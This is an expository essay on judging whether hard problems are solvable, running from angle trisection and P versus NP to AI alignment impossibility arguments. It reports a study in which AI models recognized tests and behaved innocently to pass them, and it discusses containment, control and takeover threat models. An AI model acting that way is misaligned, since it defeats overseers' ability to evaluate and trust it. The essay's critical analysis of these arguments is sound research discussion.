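# Choosing research directions when a problem may have no solution

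## What it means for a problem to have no solution

A solution to a research problem is something that meets the problem's stated requirements, such as an algorithm, a geometric construction, or a machine. The problem is solvable if a solution exists, whether or not anyone can find it. People have worked on a few unsolvable problems for centuries before anyone knew they had no solution. An impossibility proof ends the search by showing that nothing meets the requirements under the stated assumptions. Until someone produces a solution or an impossibility proof, researchers and their funders have to decide how much more effort the problem deserves without knowing which will come, if either does.

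Researchers in several fields often face this decision. Cryptographers design methods for keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, even when opponents try to break those methods. In complexity theory, researchers study how much time or memory computing tasks need, and try to prove that some need a great deal. Distributed computing is the study of how separate computers can work together when messages arrive late and some machines fail. In control theory, engineers design rules that steer a physical system, such as an aircraft or a power grid, using measurements of its behavior. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and a fair part of the work still goes into defining exactly what that means.

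### Trisecting an angle

Greek geometers could cut any angle in half with a compass and an unmarked ruler. They also wanted to cut any angle into three equal parts with the same tools, and Hippias of Elis was already trying in the fifth century BC. Nobody found a method, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that none exists.

Wantzel turned the geometry into algebra. Each step with straightedge and compass finds a point where two lines, two circles, or a line and a circle cross, and locating that point requires at most a quadratic equation. *Constructible Numbers* (Elwes, 2013) explains that every constructible length therefore comes from the starting lengths by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. Wantzel's main theorem, which *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?* (Lützen, 2009) reconstructs in detail, sharpens this result. Every constructible length is a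 root of a polynomial equation with rational coefficients that does not factor into equations of lower degree. The degree of that equation must be a power of 2, because a chain of quadratics can raise the degree only by doubling it.

Now take an angle of 60°, the case that *Unsolvable Problems* (2001), an article in the teachers' journal *delta-K*, works through. Trisecting it means constructing 20°, which comes to the same thing as constructing a segment of length $\cos 20°$. The identity $\cos 3\theta = 4\cos^3\theta - 3\cos\theta$, with $\theta = 20°$ and $y = 2\cos 20°$, gives

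$$y^3 - 3y - 1 = 0.$$

Trisecting a 60° angle with straightedge and compass would mean constructing a 20° angle, and therefore a length of 2 cos 20°, which is a root of x³ − 3x − 1. The only possible rational roots of this cubic are 1 and −1, and neither works, so it does not factor over the rational numbers. A constructible length must be a root of an irreducible polynomial with rational coefficients whose degree is a power of 2. Since 3 is not a power of 2, a 20° angle cannot be constructed. The Greeks had asked for a method that trisects every angle, so this one counterexample proves that no such method exists.

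Some trisections are still possible despite the proof. A right angle is easy to trisect, because 30° is constructible. Two marks on the straightedge make it possible to trisect every angle, by a construction usually credited to Archimedes. Draw a circle of radius $r$ around the vertex $O$, so that the arms of the angle meet it at $A$ and $B$, and extend the line $AO$ beyond the far side of the circle. Make two marks on the straightedge a distance $r$ apart. Keeping the edge on $B$, slide it until one mark is on the extended line, at $C$, and the other is on the circle, at $D$. The angle at $C$ is a third of the angle $AOB$. To see why, call it $x$. Since $CD$ and $DO$ both equal $r$, the angle $DOC$ is also $x$, so the angle $ODB$ is $2x$. Since $OD$ equals $OB$, the angle $OBD$ is also $2x$, so $AOB$ is $x + 2x = 3x$.

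So Wantzel and Archimedes were both right. "Angles cannot be trisected" is shorthand for "no method using only an unmarked straightedge and a compass trisects every angle", and each part of the longer sentence is needed. Any other claim of impossibility also refers to a set of allowed tools and a set of cases, and it may be false if either changes.

### Five situations that look alike

Someone who keeps failing at a problem may be attempting something impossible, like the Greeks who tried to trisect an arbitrary angle with compass and straightedge. But other situations feel much the same to the person working on the problem.

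In the trisectors' case the requirements contradict each other, though nobody could have noticed by reading them. The only way forward is to give one of them up. Requirements can also conflict with a law of nature. *Mathematical Problems* (Hilbert, 1900) gives the example of perpetual motion. After many failures to build such a machine, physicists asked instead what relations must hold between the forces of nature if the machine is impossible, and this led them to the conservation of energy.

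Every question in a family can have an answer even when no single procedure answers them all. Such a family is called undecidable. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program eventually stops on a given input or runs forever. Suppose some program $H$ always got this right. Then one could write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program, uses $H$ to check whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if $H$ predicts a halt and halting if $H$ predicts a loop. When $D$ is given its own text, whatever $H$ predicts is wrong, so $H$ cannot exist. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, used a similar argument to show that the *Entscheidungsproblem*, Hilbert's request for a procedure to determine which logical formulas are provable, "can have no solution". Rice's theorem later extended the halting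 result to almost any question about what programs compute. Many individual programs still have easy proofs that they halt, and undecidability is no obstacle to a researcher who needs only those.

A third possibility is that the accepted axioms do not settle the question. The continuum hypothesis, the first problem on Hilbert's 1900 list, states that any infinite collection of real numbers can be matched one-to-one with either the whole numbers or all the real numbers, so there is no size in between. Together, Kurt Gödel in 1940 and Paul Cohen in 1963 proved that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it, provided those axioms are consistent. Logicians sometimes call such a single statement "undecidable" too, but in a different sense from the halting problem, which is an infinite family of questions without a common algorithm. When he presented the list, Hilbert said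 that every definite mathematical problem must be settled, either by an answer or by a proof that any attempt to solve it must fail. Whether Gödel and Cohen's result counts as such a settlement is partly a matter of taste. It ended the search for a proof from the usual axioms, and some set theorists began looking for new axioms instead.

Other problems have solutions, but finding them takes too many resources or too long to be useful. Complexity theorists describe this difficulty using the classes P and NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input's length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check that quickly. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity,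 2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can easily check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all of them. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question, still open in December 2026, is whether every problem in NP is also in P. Fortnow, like most of the field, expects the answer to be no.

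The best-known problem in NP is 3-SAT. It starts with $n$ variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of rules such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each rule has three parts and holds if at least one part is true. The question is whether some setting of the variables makes every rule hold. Ten variables have 1,024 settings; 300 variables have about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

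In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. This was a hardness assumption, an unproved statement that a computing task cannot be done within given resources, which researchers use as a premise for other results. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm's running time has an exponent proportional to $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, which grows more slowly than $n$. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm simply tries every setting on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (the rules). That threshold has 39,457 digits, and no computer will ever hold an input of that size. Szeider's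 calculation applies only to OpenAI's algorithm, and somebody may find a better one next year. A judgment that a problem is impractical to solve therefore depends on which methods are known.

Finally, a problem may be too vague to have an answer. Nobody can solve such a problem, or prove it impossible, until someone specifies what would count as a solution. Fortnow points out that people ask P versus NP both as a formal question about the two classes and as an informal question about whether anyone can solve NP problems efficiently, and that the answers could differ. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while existing software works well on the cases people care about. A proof would settle the formal question but might do little to answer the informal one. The definition of AI alignment above is also too vague, because it does not specify whose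 intentions count when designers and users disagree.

### What failure can and cannot settle

One solution, which anyone can check, is enough to show that a problem is solvable. Showing that it has no solution requires an impossibility proof, because failed attempts, however many there are, rule out at most the methods that people tried.

Failing to solve a problem does not show that it has no solution, because failure has many other possible causes. Hilbert thought that "perhaps in most cases" people fail because they have not yet solved some simpler problem, and that they also fail because they have not found the more general point of view from which the problem is easy. Occasionally, he thought, they fail because they seek a solution "under insufficient hypotheses or in an incorrect sense", as the trisectors did.

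Some problems go unsolved for a long time because they are impossible, and others because they are difficult. Most mathematicians since Pappus, in late antiquity, correctly believed that trisection was impossible, but for some fifteen centuries they had no proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics, which had been difficult but not impossible. The manuscripts included a proof of the unique games conjecture, a statement from 2002 about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain computing problems. Fortnow writes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it received. The rest may still have solutions, since failure by a strong and persistent solver may reasonably lower the probability one assigns to a solution existing, but not to zero.

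Impossibility is hard to prove because a proof must rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of. Wantzel managed it because a straightedge and compass allow only a few kinds of step, all of which reduce to quadratics. Algorithms vary far more. Fortnow notes that proving P differs from NP would require showing that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of the weights in a neural network. Attempted proofs tend to fail at this step. For example, one journal article claimed to prove that SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, requires something close to exhaustive search. In *Comment on “SAT requires exhaustive search”*, Allender and Williams (2026) objected that the argument rested on an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

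Even Wantzel's proof had a gap, because he concluded that a certain equation does not factor without first showing that it has no repeated roots. Julius Petersen's 1877 textbook contains the missing step, but Lützen found no sign that anyone had noticed the gap in Wantzel's own paper until Robin Hartshorne pointed it out more than a century and a half after the paper appeared. The theorem was true, but a claimed impossibility proof deserves the same checking as a claimed solution, and Wantzel's did not get it because hardly anyone read it. Lützen attributes this to the fact that most mathematicians of the 1830s counted only a construction as a solution. They saw a proof that no construction existed as a remark about mathematics, useful mainly for saving people's time. The Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel had already suggested asking first whether a solution exists and looking for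 one only if it does. Abel's question always has an answer, and a proof of impossibility counts as a full success.

### The choices open to a researcher

The history of trisection shows most of the ways to respond to a problem of unknown status. One can attack it directly, as geometers did for two thousand years, or try to prove it impossible. One can reframe it, which means replacing it with a related problem by weakening a requirement, adding an assumption or changing what counts as success. Allowing marks on the straightedge is a reframing. One can take a special case, such as the right angle, and get a partial result, which is a solution to a special case, a weaker version or one component of the full problem. One can wait for better tools; Wantzel's proof relied on algebra that Lagrange and Gauss had published only between 1770 and 1801. Or one can abandon the problem, as the Paris Academy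 of Sciences did in 1775 when it stopped examining trisections, sixty-two years before anyone rigorously proved that general trisection was impossible.

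## Stating a problem so that it can be solved or refuted

Trisecting an arbitrary angle is impossible with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, but it would have been possible if the Greeks had allowed marks on the straightedge. Conditions like this often go unstated, and two people can then argue for years about whether a problem is solvable while having different problems in mind. A problem statement that can be solved or refuted has to specify what to build, which inputs or systems it must handle, what an opponent can do, what time and information each side has, and how often the result may fail.

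*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example in which all of these matter. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code whether each one may run. Suppose the only rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. Stated in full, the problem would be to build a checker that reads any program, always finishes, and approves exactly the programs that never open the safe. It has unlimited time but may make no mistakes, even if the programs' author has read the checker's code.

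No such checker exists. A program could run some other computation and open the safe when that computation finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Even short programs can be hard to check. One goes through the even numbers above 2 and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

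Most changes to the problem statement change the answer. A checker that only has to catch violations can run each program and raise the alarm if the safe opens, but it can never confirm this way that a program follows the rule. If the rule covers only the first $T$ steps, the checker can run the program for $T$ steps, and Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker must take about that long on some programs. A checker that may reject some compliant programs can require a proof of compliance before approving any program. The checker could also be allowed to make mistakes. In simulations of 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. Other changes make the problem harder. If every program must eventually answer every request, no procedure can reliably confirm either compliance or violations.

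### The order of "for every" and "there exists"

"For every lock there exists a key that opens it" is true in most hotels. "There exists a key that opens every lock" is true only if the hotel has a master key. The same swap matters for a checker $C$ that has to predict whether a program $p$ halts:

$$\forall p\ \exists C:\ C \text{ is right about } p \qquad\qquad \exists C\ \forall p:\ C \text{ is right about } p$$

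Here $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there exists". The statement on the left is trivially true, because one checker always prints "halts", another always prints "runs forever", and one of them is right about any given program, although we may not know which. The statement on the right is false, by Turing's argument.

The order also determines who moves first. A cryptographer must find one cipher that withstands every feasible attack, because attackers can study the cipher before they choose an attack. Finding a cipher that withstands a single attack known in advance would usually be easy. Undecidability proofs give the opponent the same advantage. The program $D$ in the halting proof was written to defeat one particular checker, $H$. Some other checker could be right about $D$, but another program, constructed the same way, would defeat that checker.

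### Problems that share the name "alignment"

*The problem with the word alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several problems that people treat as one. They include preventing AI agents from taking over, making an AI's reasoning intelligible to people, and getting advanced AI to learn a human utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much people want them). *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related problems.

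Making a definition formal does not always help. Yampolskiy quotes a definition from a writer named Worley, in which an AI is aligned with a person over a set of choices if the AI ranks $y$ at least as high as $x$ whenever the person does. An AI that is indifferent to everything meets this definition, because it ranks all choices equally. The definition therefore also has to require that the AI be somewhat useful.

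The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines what would count as a solution in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* People must build superintelligent AI agents, become able to draw safely on the agents' main abilities, and gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence. They must do this without a loss of control, meaning an outcome in which AI systems that seek power against their designers' and users' intentions end up dominant. Carlsmith deliberately leaves out some stronger demands, such as staying safe permanently or scaling up safely to the most powerful AI possible.

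At least six different claims can therefore pass for "alignment is possible", and they do not all have the same status.

| Claim | Answer as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One procedure decides, for any program, whether it is aligned | False, if alignment depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs |
| At least one aligned system exists | True if a system that does nothing counts; open for a system that delivers the main benefits of superintelligence |
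| Someone can prove that one particular system is aligned | True for simple programs with formal requirements; open for superintelligent systems |
| One procedure decides, for any self-modifying system, whether it will still be aligned after its next change | False if the changes are unrestricted |
| Some system stays aligned through all its future versions | True for simple systems whose permitted changes preserve a proved property; open for superintelligent ones |
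| Someone builds a useful aligned system before a given date | No theorem settles this; it depends on the date, the methods and the effort |

The claim with a date can fail even if the others hold. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, as saying he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances with 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing. Yudkowsky has also written that the problem is more likely solvable but not solved in time than humanly impossible.

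### Rice's theorem and the containment argument

The best-known impossibility arguments about alignment use a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The Alignment Forum's article *Rice's Theorem* explains that, for any nontrivial property of the functions that programs compute, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program's function has it. A property is nontrivial if some of these functions have it and others don't. The theorem applies to a program's behavior, not its text, so it doesn't rule out checking whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines.

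The proof turns a checker for the property $P$ into a checker for halting. Let $Q$ be a program that has $P$, and assume that a program that never outputs anything lacks $P$; if it has $P$, the same argument works with "has" and "lacks" exchanged. To find out whether a program $M$ halts on input $w$, write a new program $N$ that, given any input $x$, first runs $M$ on $w$, ignores the result, and then runs $Q$ on $x$. If $M$ halts on $w$, then $N$ computes the same function as $Q$ and has $P$. If $M$ runs forever, $N$ never outputs anything and lacks $P$. A checker for $P$ would therefore solve the halting problem.

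*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) defines a machine as containable if some control strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm to humans and allows them otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure that decides whether any program $R$, run on any input $D$, will harm humans. No such procedure exists, because a program could run an arbitrary computation and harm humans once that computation finishes. Deciding whether the program will cause harm would then require deciding whether the computation finishes, and no procedure can do that for every computation.

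The conclusion about superintelligence also assumes that a superintelligent program can simulate any other program and receives input as complex as the state of the world. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects to this step. It points out that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, and nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle. People have reasons for choosing which procedures to follow, and a superintelligence presumably would too. It could also simulate a harmful program without acting on its output.

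Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate another objection, that one could restrict the class of programs. They answer that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty could not operate within such limits. That may be true, but it is a judgment about engineering and does not follow from the theorem. They also accept that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily low, though never zero. They prove that a perfect test for all programs is impossible, but a developer might reasonably settle for much less.

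### Choosing a system that someone can verify

The standard reply to arguments from Rice's theorem is that a designer needs only one good program, not a way to classify all programs. *Design implement and verify*, a discussion on LessWrong, gives the example of a calculator. A perverse programmer could write an addition routine that simulates some unrelated machine and gives a wrong sum if the machine halts. Nobody can check every routine of this kind, but a person who wants a calculator can write a different routine.

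Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) build on this reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no procedure can test an arbitrary AI, and propose assembling AI systems from parts and operations already proved to preserve the desired property. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes the simplest design, which combines a model that always halts with a judge function that labels each output acceptable or not. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a harmless one that the judge accepts, so every final output passes whatever the model produces.

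This is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the judge, which Melo and colleagues assume is already given. They say that specifying it is the main practical difficulty. They also acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned. It only makes the question of alignment decidable, and deciding it can still take far too long. Checking a model on every input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, would take about $10^{301}$ runs. Cleverer methods exist, but *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT, even for feedforward networks, which pass data through a fixed series of layers.

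Safety is harder to verify in a system that rewrites itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds to Melo and colleagues. He agrees that exhaustive search can check one fixed, finite system. But he concludes from Rice's theorem that if the rule for making changes can turn a safe system into an unsafe one, no algorithm can determine in advance, for every system, whether it will remain safe after its next modification. He adds that the theorem need not apply if the system is limited to a small, fixed set of permitted changes. This limit reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement, but the theorem gives no estimate of how much.

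The standard reply refutes the claim that Rice's theorem makes alignment impossible, but it does not show that anyone can build a powerful system and verify it. The reply also depends on a designer picking the program. Developers of large neural networks instead pick an architecture, data and a training method, and training then sets billions of numbers that nobody chose to make a proof easier. Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about the resulting network, but there is little reason to expect a short one.

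### Perfect control

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy asks for more than containment. He wants humanity to remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He deliberately considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he requires complete safety because he thinks partial safety means nothing when extinction is possible.

He distinguishes several kinds of control using a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. With more freedom to interpret the order, it might pull onto the shoulder, or guess that the passenger needs a restroom and drive to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has concluded that a workout would help.

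Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with the order "Disobey!" An AI that obeys it has disobeyed, and an AI that disobeys it has also failed to follow an order. He argues against delegated control on the grounds that a superior adviser must have values different from ours to be useful, so following its advice would gradually replace our values. He thinks every option between explicit and delegated control gives up some safety for some control.

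The "Disobey!" argument works only against a system that must carry out every order anyone can phrase, which no human employee could do either. A designer can instead ask for obedience to orders that do not contradict themselves, and would lose very little. The argument about advisers is not a proof, because a doctor can want exactly what the patient wants and still be useful by knowing more medicine. Yampolskiy's point about malicious users is stronger. An AI that obeys everyone will obey them too, which is a reason to specify whose orders count.

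A solution for the worst case, self-improving superintelligence, would presumably also work for weaker systems, but a proof that the worst case is unsolvable would not apply to them. Yampolskiy himself, for example, describes a tic-tac-toe program as fully controllable.

### What finite testing can establish

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues without computability theory that, whatever goals developers give a language model, they can never know whether it has learned a misaligned interpretation of them until it misbehaves. Any finite set of tests, however large, leaves some situations untested. For each system that behaves well everywhere, infinitely many others would give the same answers on the tests but behave badly in some untested situation.

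AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so those other systems are not purely hypothetical. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which models recognized tests and behaved innocently to pass ones they would otherwise have failed. Such a model's bad behavior would appear in the situations that were not tested.

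Any finite record of good behavior is consistent with infinitely many bad futures. This is equally true of bridges, medicines and people, yet we still have good reasons to trust some bridges more than others. Tests can support a claim about the probability of failure. If a system passes $n$ independent tests drawn at random from the situations it will face, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate $p$ is below about $3/n$, because at any higher rate its chance of passing every test, $(1-p)^n$, would be less than 0.05. Ten thousand passes give a bound of 0.0003, which still allows 300,000 failures over a billion uses. The calculation is invalid if the system behaves differently when it detects a test.

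*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, which are tests it would probably fail if it were false. Researchers can also use evidence other than behavior. A proof about a program's code can cover infinitely many inputs, as it does for a program that always returns 0. A method for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents, would provide another kind of evidence. Arvan is right that finite testing cannot give certainty. It does not follow that testing is an illusion, though anyone who relies on it should explain why the model would not recognize the tests.

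### Control over the long run

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that even an AI that starts out safe would not stay safe. Ellen's post *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* discusses their argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence. Machines that maintain and reproduce themselves need particular temperatures, materials and supplies of energy, which differ from what humans need. As the machines copy, repair and modify themselves, their parts vary, and the variants whose effects help them persist become more common, whether or not anyone intended this. A controller would have to detect and correct the harmful effects before they built up, but the machinery affects its surroundings in more ways than any controller built into it could model. Landry and Ellen conclude that, over a long enough time, the environment drifts toward what machines need and becomes lethal to humans.

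A strong reply is that a controller only needs to keep a limited number of quantities, such as the temperature and composition of the air, within bounds. It does not need to model every effect, just as a thermostat can hold a room at 20°C without predicting the weather. Selection also needs variation that copies inherit, and digital error correction can make inherited errors extremely rare. Landry and Ellen could answer that error correction protects stored code, while selection also acts on physical parts and on effects nobody is measuring. The disagreement is then about how quickly harmful variants appear and how quickly a controller could find and remove them, which an informal argument cannot settle. Even if Landry and Ellen are right about the distant future, a system that stays safe for several centuries would be a solution in Carlsmith's sense.

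Other people doubt that alignment is the kind of thing that has a solution. Nate Sharpe, in *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, compares it to marriage, parenting and relations between countries, which people maintain and renegotiate without finishing. He expects alignment to need continual correction because both AI systems and the people they serve will change. One commenter replied that an automated system good at managing and negotiating would itself be the solution. Control engineers would probably agree, since an autopilot counts as a solution to holding an aircraft's course even though it makes corrections for the whole flight.

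The autopilot has a fixed target, though, while Sharpe expects the target in alignment to move. One way to make sense of his position is that each year has a method that keeps AI aligned that year, but no single method works for every year. Someone who holds this view can be optimistic about each year's work and still think nobody will ever publish "the solution".

### A checklist for impossibility claims

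Anyone who meets a claim that some problem has no solution can put these questions to it:

1. Is there a proof? Yudkowsky, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, separates a mathematical proof from stated axioms from the more common meaning of "impossible", which is "I can't see any way to do that."
2. What exactly does the claim rule out? Write it with "for every" and "there exists" in the right order. It may exclude only a general test for solutions, and leave the solutions themselves untouched.
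3. Which cases does the proof depend on? If it needs a program that contains its own checker, ask whether anyone would build one. A malicious opponent might.
4. How much time, memory and information does the proof allow each side? An undecidable question can become decidable with a time limit, and still cost too much to answer.
5. Does the proof need perfection? Try allowing one failure in a million, or some false alarms.
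6. Do the formal terms mean what the ordinary words mean? A theorem about "harm" or "control" may use a definition that nobody would accept outside the proof.
7. Does the argument prove too much? Apply it to a calculator, a bridge or a trustworthy colleague.
8. Which premises are mathematics, and which are guesses about how machines, markets or people will behave?
9. What is the smallest change to the requirements that makes the proof fail, and would a solution to the changed problem still be worth having?

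## Estimating the chance that a solution exists

Geometers failed for two thousand years to trisect the angle with compass and straightedge because no method exists, but complexity theorists also failed for twenty-four years to prove the unique games conjecture, which was true and had a proof. During either run of failures, a researcher could still have estimated the chance of success. Each failure should lower that estimate, and the drop should be larger if the attempt was more likely to work.

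### Updating after a failed attempt

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Let $p$ be the credence, before an attempt, that a problem is solvable. Let $F$ be the chance that the attempt would have found a solution if one exists. The attempt can fail because the problem is solvable and the researcher missed the solution, which has probability $p(1-F)$, or because the problem has no solution, which has probability $1-p$. By Bayes' theorem, the credence after the failure is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

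$$\frac{p(1-F)}{p(1-F)+(1-p)}=\frac{p(1-F)}{1-pF}.$$

A failed attempt substantially lowers the credence that a solution exists only if the attempt was likely to find one. Suppose the credence before the attempt is $p = 0.7$. If the attempt had a 9% chance of finding a solution, assuming one exists, the credence after failure is $0.637/0.937$, or about 0.68. If it had a 60% chance, the new credence is $0.28/0.58$, or about 0.48.

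Each failure multiplies the odds that the problem is solvable by $1-F$. Ten independent attempts, each with a 9% chance of succeeding if a solution exists, therefore multiply the odds by $0.91^{10}$, or about 0.39, roughly the same as one attempt with $F = 0.61$. But attempts are rarely independent. If ten people try the same unsuccessful idea, the tenth failure adds almost no evidence to the first. The number of years a problem has been open is therefore a poor guide to $F$.

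A researcher can estimate $F$ from a difficulty distribution, which is a probability distribution over how much work a problem would take, with some probability that no amount is enough. Suppose she thinks a solvable version of the problem is equally likely to take 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 or 1,000–10,000 person-years. After 10 person-years of failure, $F$ is a quarter, and a credence of 0.7 that a solution exists falls to 0.64. The credence falls to 0.54 after 100 person-years and 0.37 after 1,000. The first ten person-years lower it by 0.06, and the next ninety lower it by only 0.10.

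### The evidence that P differs from NP

In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* (2014), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability that P differs from NP closer to 99% than to 50%. He was replying to people who thought that, without a proof, there was no reason to favor either answer.

Aaronson's main evidence is a long series of near misses. Researchers have proved that tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, and have found fast algorithms for tens of thousands of others. A fast algorithm for any one of the NP-complete problems would prove that P equals NP. In Set Cover, for example, the task is to cover $n$ items using as few sets as possible from a given collection. A simple, fast algorithm always finds a cover at most $\ln n$ times the size of the smallest one. Other researchers, using entirely different methods, proved that if any fast algorithm could guarantee $(1-\varepsilon)\ln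 n$, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, then P would equal NP. If their proof had also worked at $\ln n$, the simple algorithm would have proved that P equals NP. Aaronson gives several such cases, and in all of them the known algorithms come right up to the limit set by the hardness proofs without crossing it, which would be a strange coincidence if P equalled NP.

These near misses give $F$ a high value for the search for a fast algorithm. The failure to prove that P differs from NP is much weaker evidence, because such proofs are hard to find even when the statement is true. Aaronson makes this point and adds that he knows of no comparable near misses on the other side.

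Aaronson used the same kind of evidence for a stronger claim, that 3-SAT takes exponential time. He and two co-authors had found an algorithm that approximately solves certain games of size $N$ in about $N^{\log N}$ steps. They had also found a way to turn a 3-SAT problem with $n$ variables into a game of size about $2^{\sqrt n}$. Combining the two solves 3-SAT in about $2^{n}$ steps, up to a constant in the exponent, which is no better than trying every setting of the variables. A moderately faster algorithm, or a moderately smaller game, would have beaten exhaustive search by a wide margin. Aaronson asked why results like these kept failing to produce a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT if one existed.

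### The exponential time hypothesis and the unique games conjecture

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) by finding a subexponential algorithm. The exponent of its running time is proportional to $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$. The algorithm also handles rules with any fixed number of parts and counts the solutions. Computational Complexity reports that Anthropic released its own refutation, and that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

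The saving over exhaustive search is tiny. Ignoring the constant and taking logarithms to base 2, the exponent is $n$ when $n$ is 65,536, three-quarters of $n$ when $n$ is $2^{64}$, and half of $n$ only when $n$ is $2^{256}$. This probably explains why Aaronson's evidence misled him about 3-SAT. His near misses would have revealed an algorithm that takes about $2^{n^{2/3}}$ steps, but $F$ was low for one this close to $2^n$. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would save far more, so the near misses are still good evidence that P differs from NP.

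The refutation of ETH also refuted the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), because SETH implies ETH. SETH is the conjecture that no algorithm can keep beating exhaustive search by a fixed fraction of the exponent as the rules of a satisfiability problem get longer. Researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other algorithms were close to the best possible, including the standard one for edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string of text into another. Those arguments no longer hold, though Fortnow points out that their conclusions may still be true. The new algorithm does not improve on existing ones for Subset Sum or the Traveling Salesman problem, because rewriting either as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

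By contrast, OpenAI's AI proved the unique games conjecture in the same month. In a unique game, each rule connects two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture states that, when the variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from games in which hardly any can. In 2014 Aaronson had listed unique games among the few problems that nobody could classify as either easy or NP-complete. With the conjecture proved, a number of results that had depended on it now depend only on P differing from NP. One of them concerns vertex cover, the task of choosing as few points in a network as possible so that every link touches at least one of them. If P differs from NP, then for any fixed number below 2, no fast algorithm can guarantee a choice at most that many times the size of the smallest.

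Ten years earlier, Fortnow had discussed both assumptions in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He wrote that nobody could be completely confident in SETH or the unique games conjecture, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove such assumptions in the near future. The forecast held for SETH, which lasted another decade, but it was not a reason to think that SETH was true. People may be unlikely to disprove a statement soon either because it is true or because the disproof is difficult.

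In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls his forecasts about the unique games conjecture. He believed throughout that it was true, but he was much worse at predicting when it would be proved. In 2006 he predicted a proof by 2011, which was wrong. In 2016 he predicted one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he predicted one by 2046, which was also right, but he had been thinking of ten to twenty years and it took less than one.

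### Confidence with little behind it

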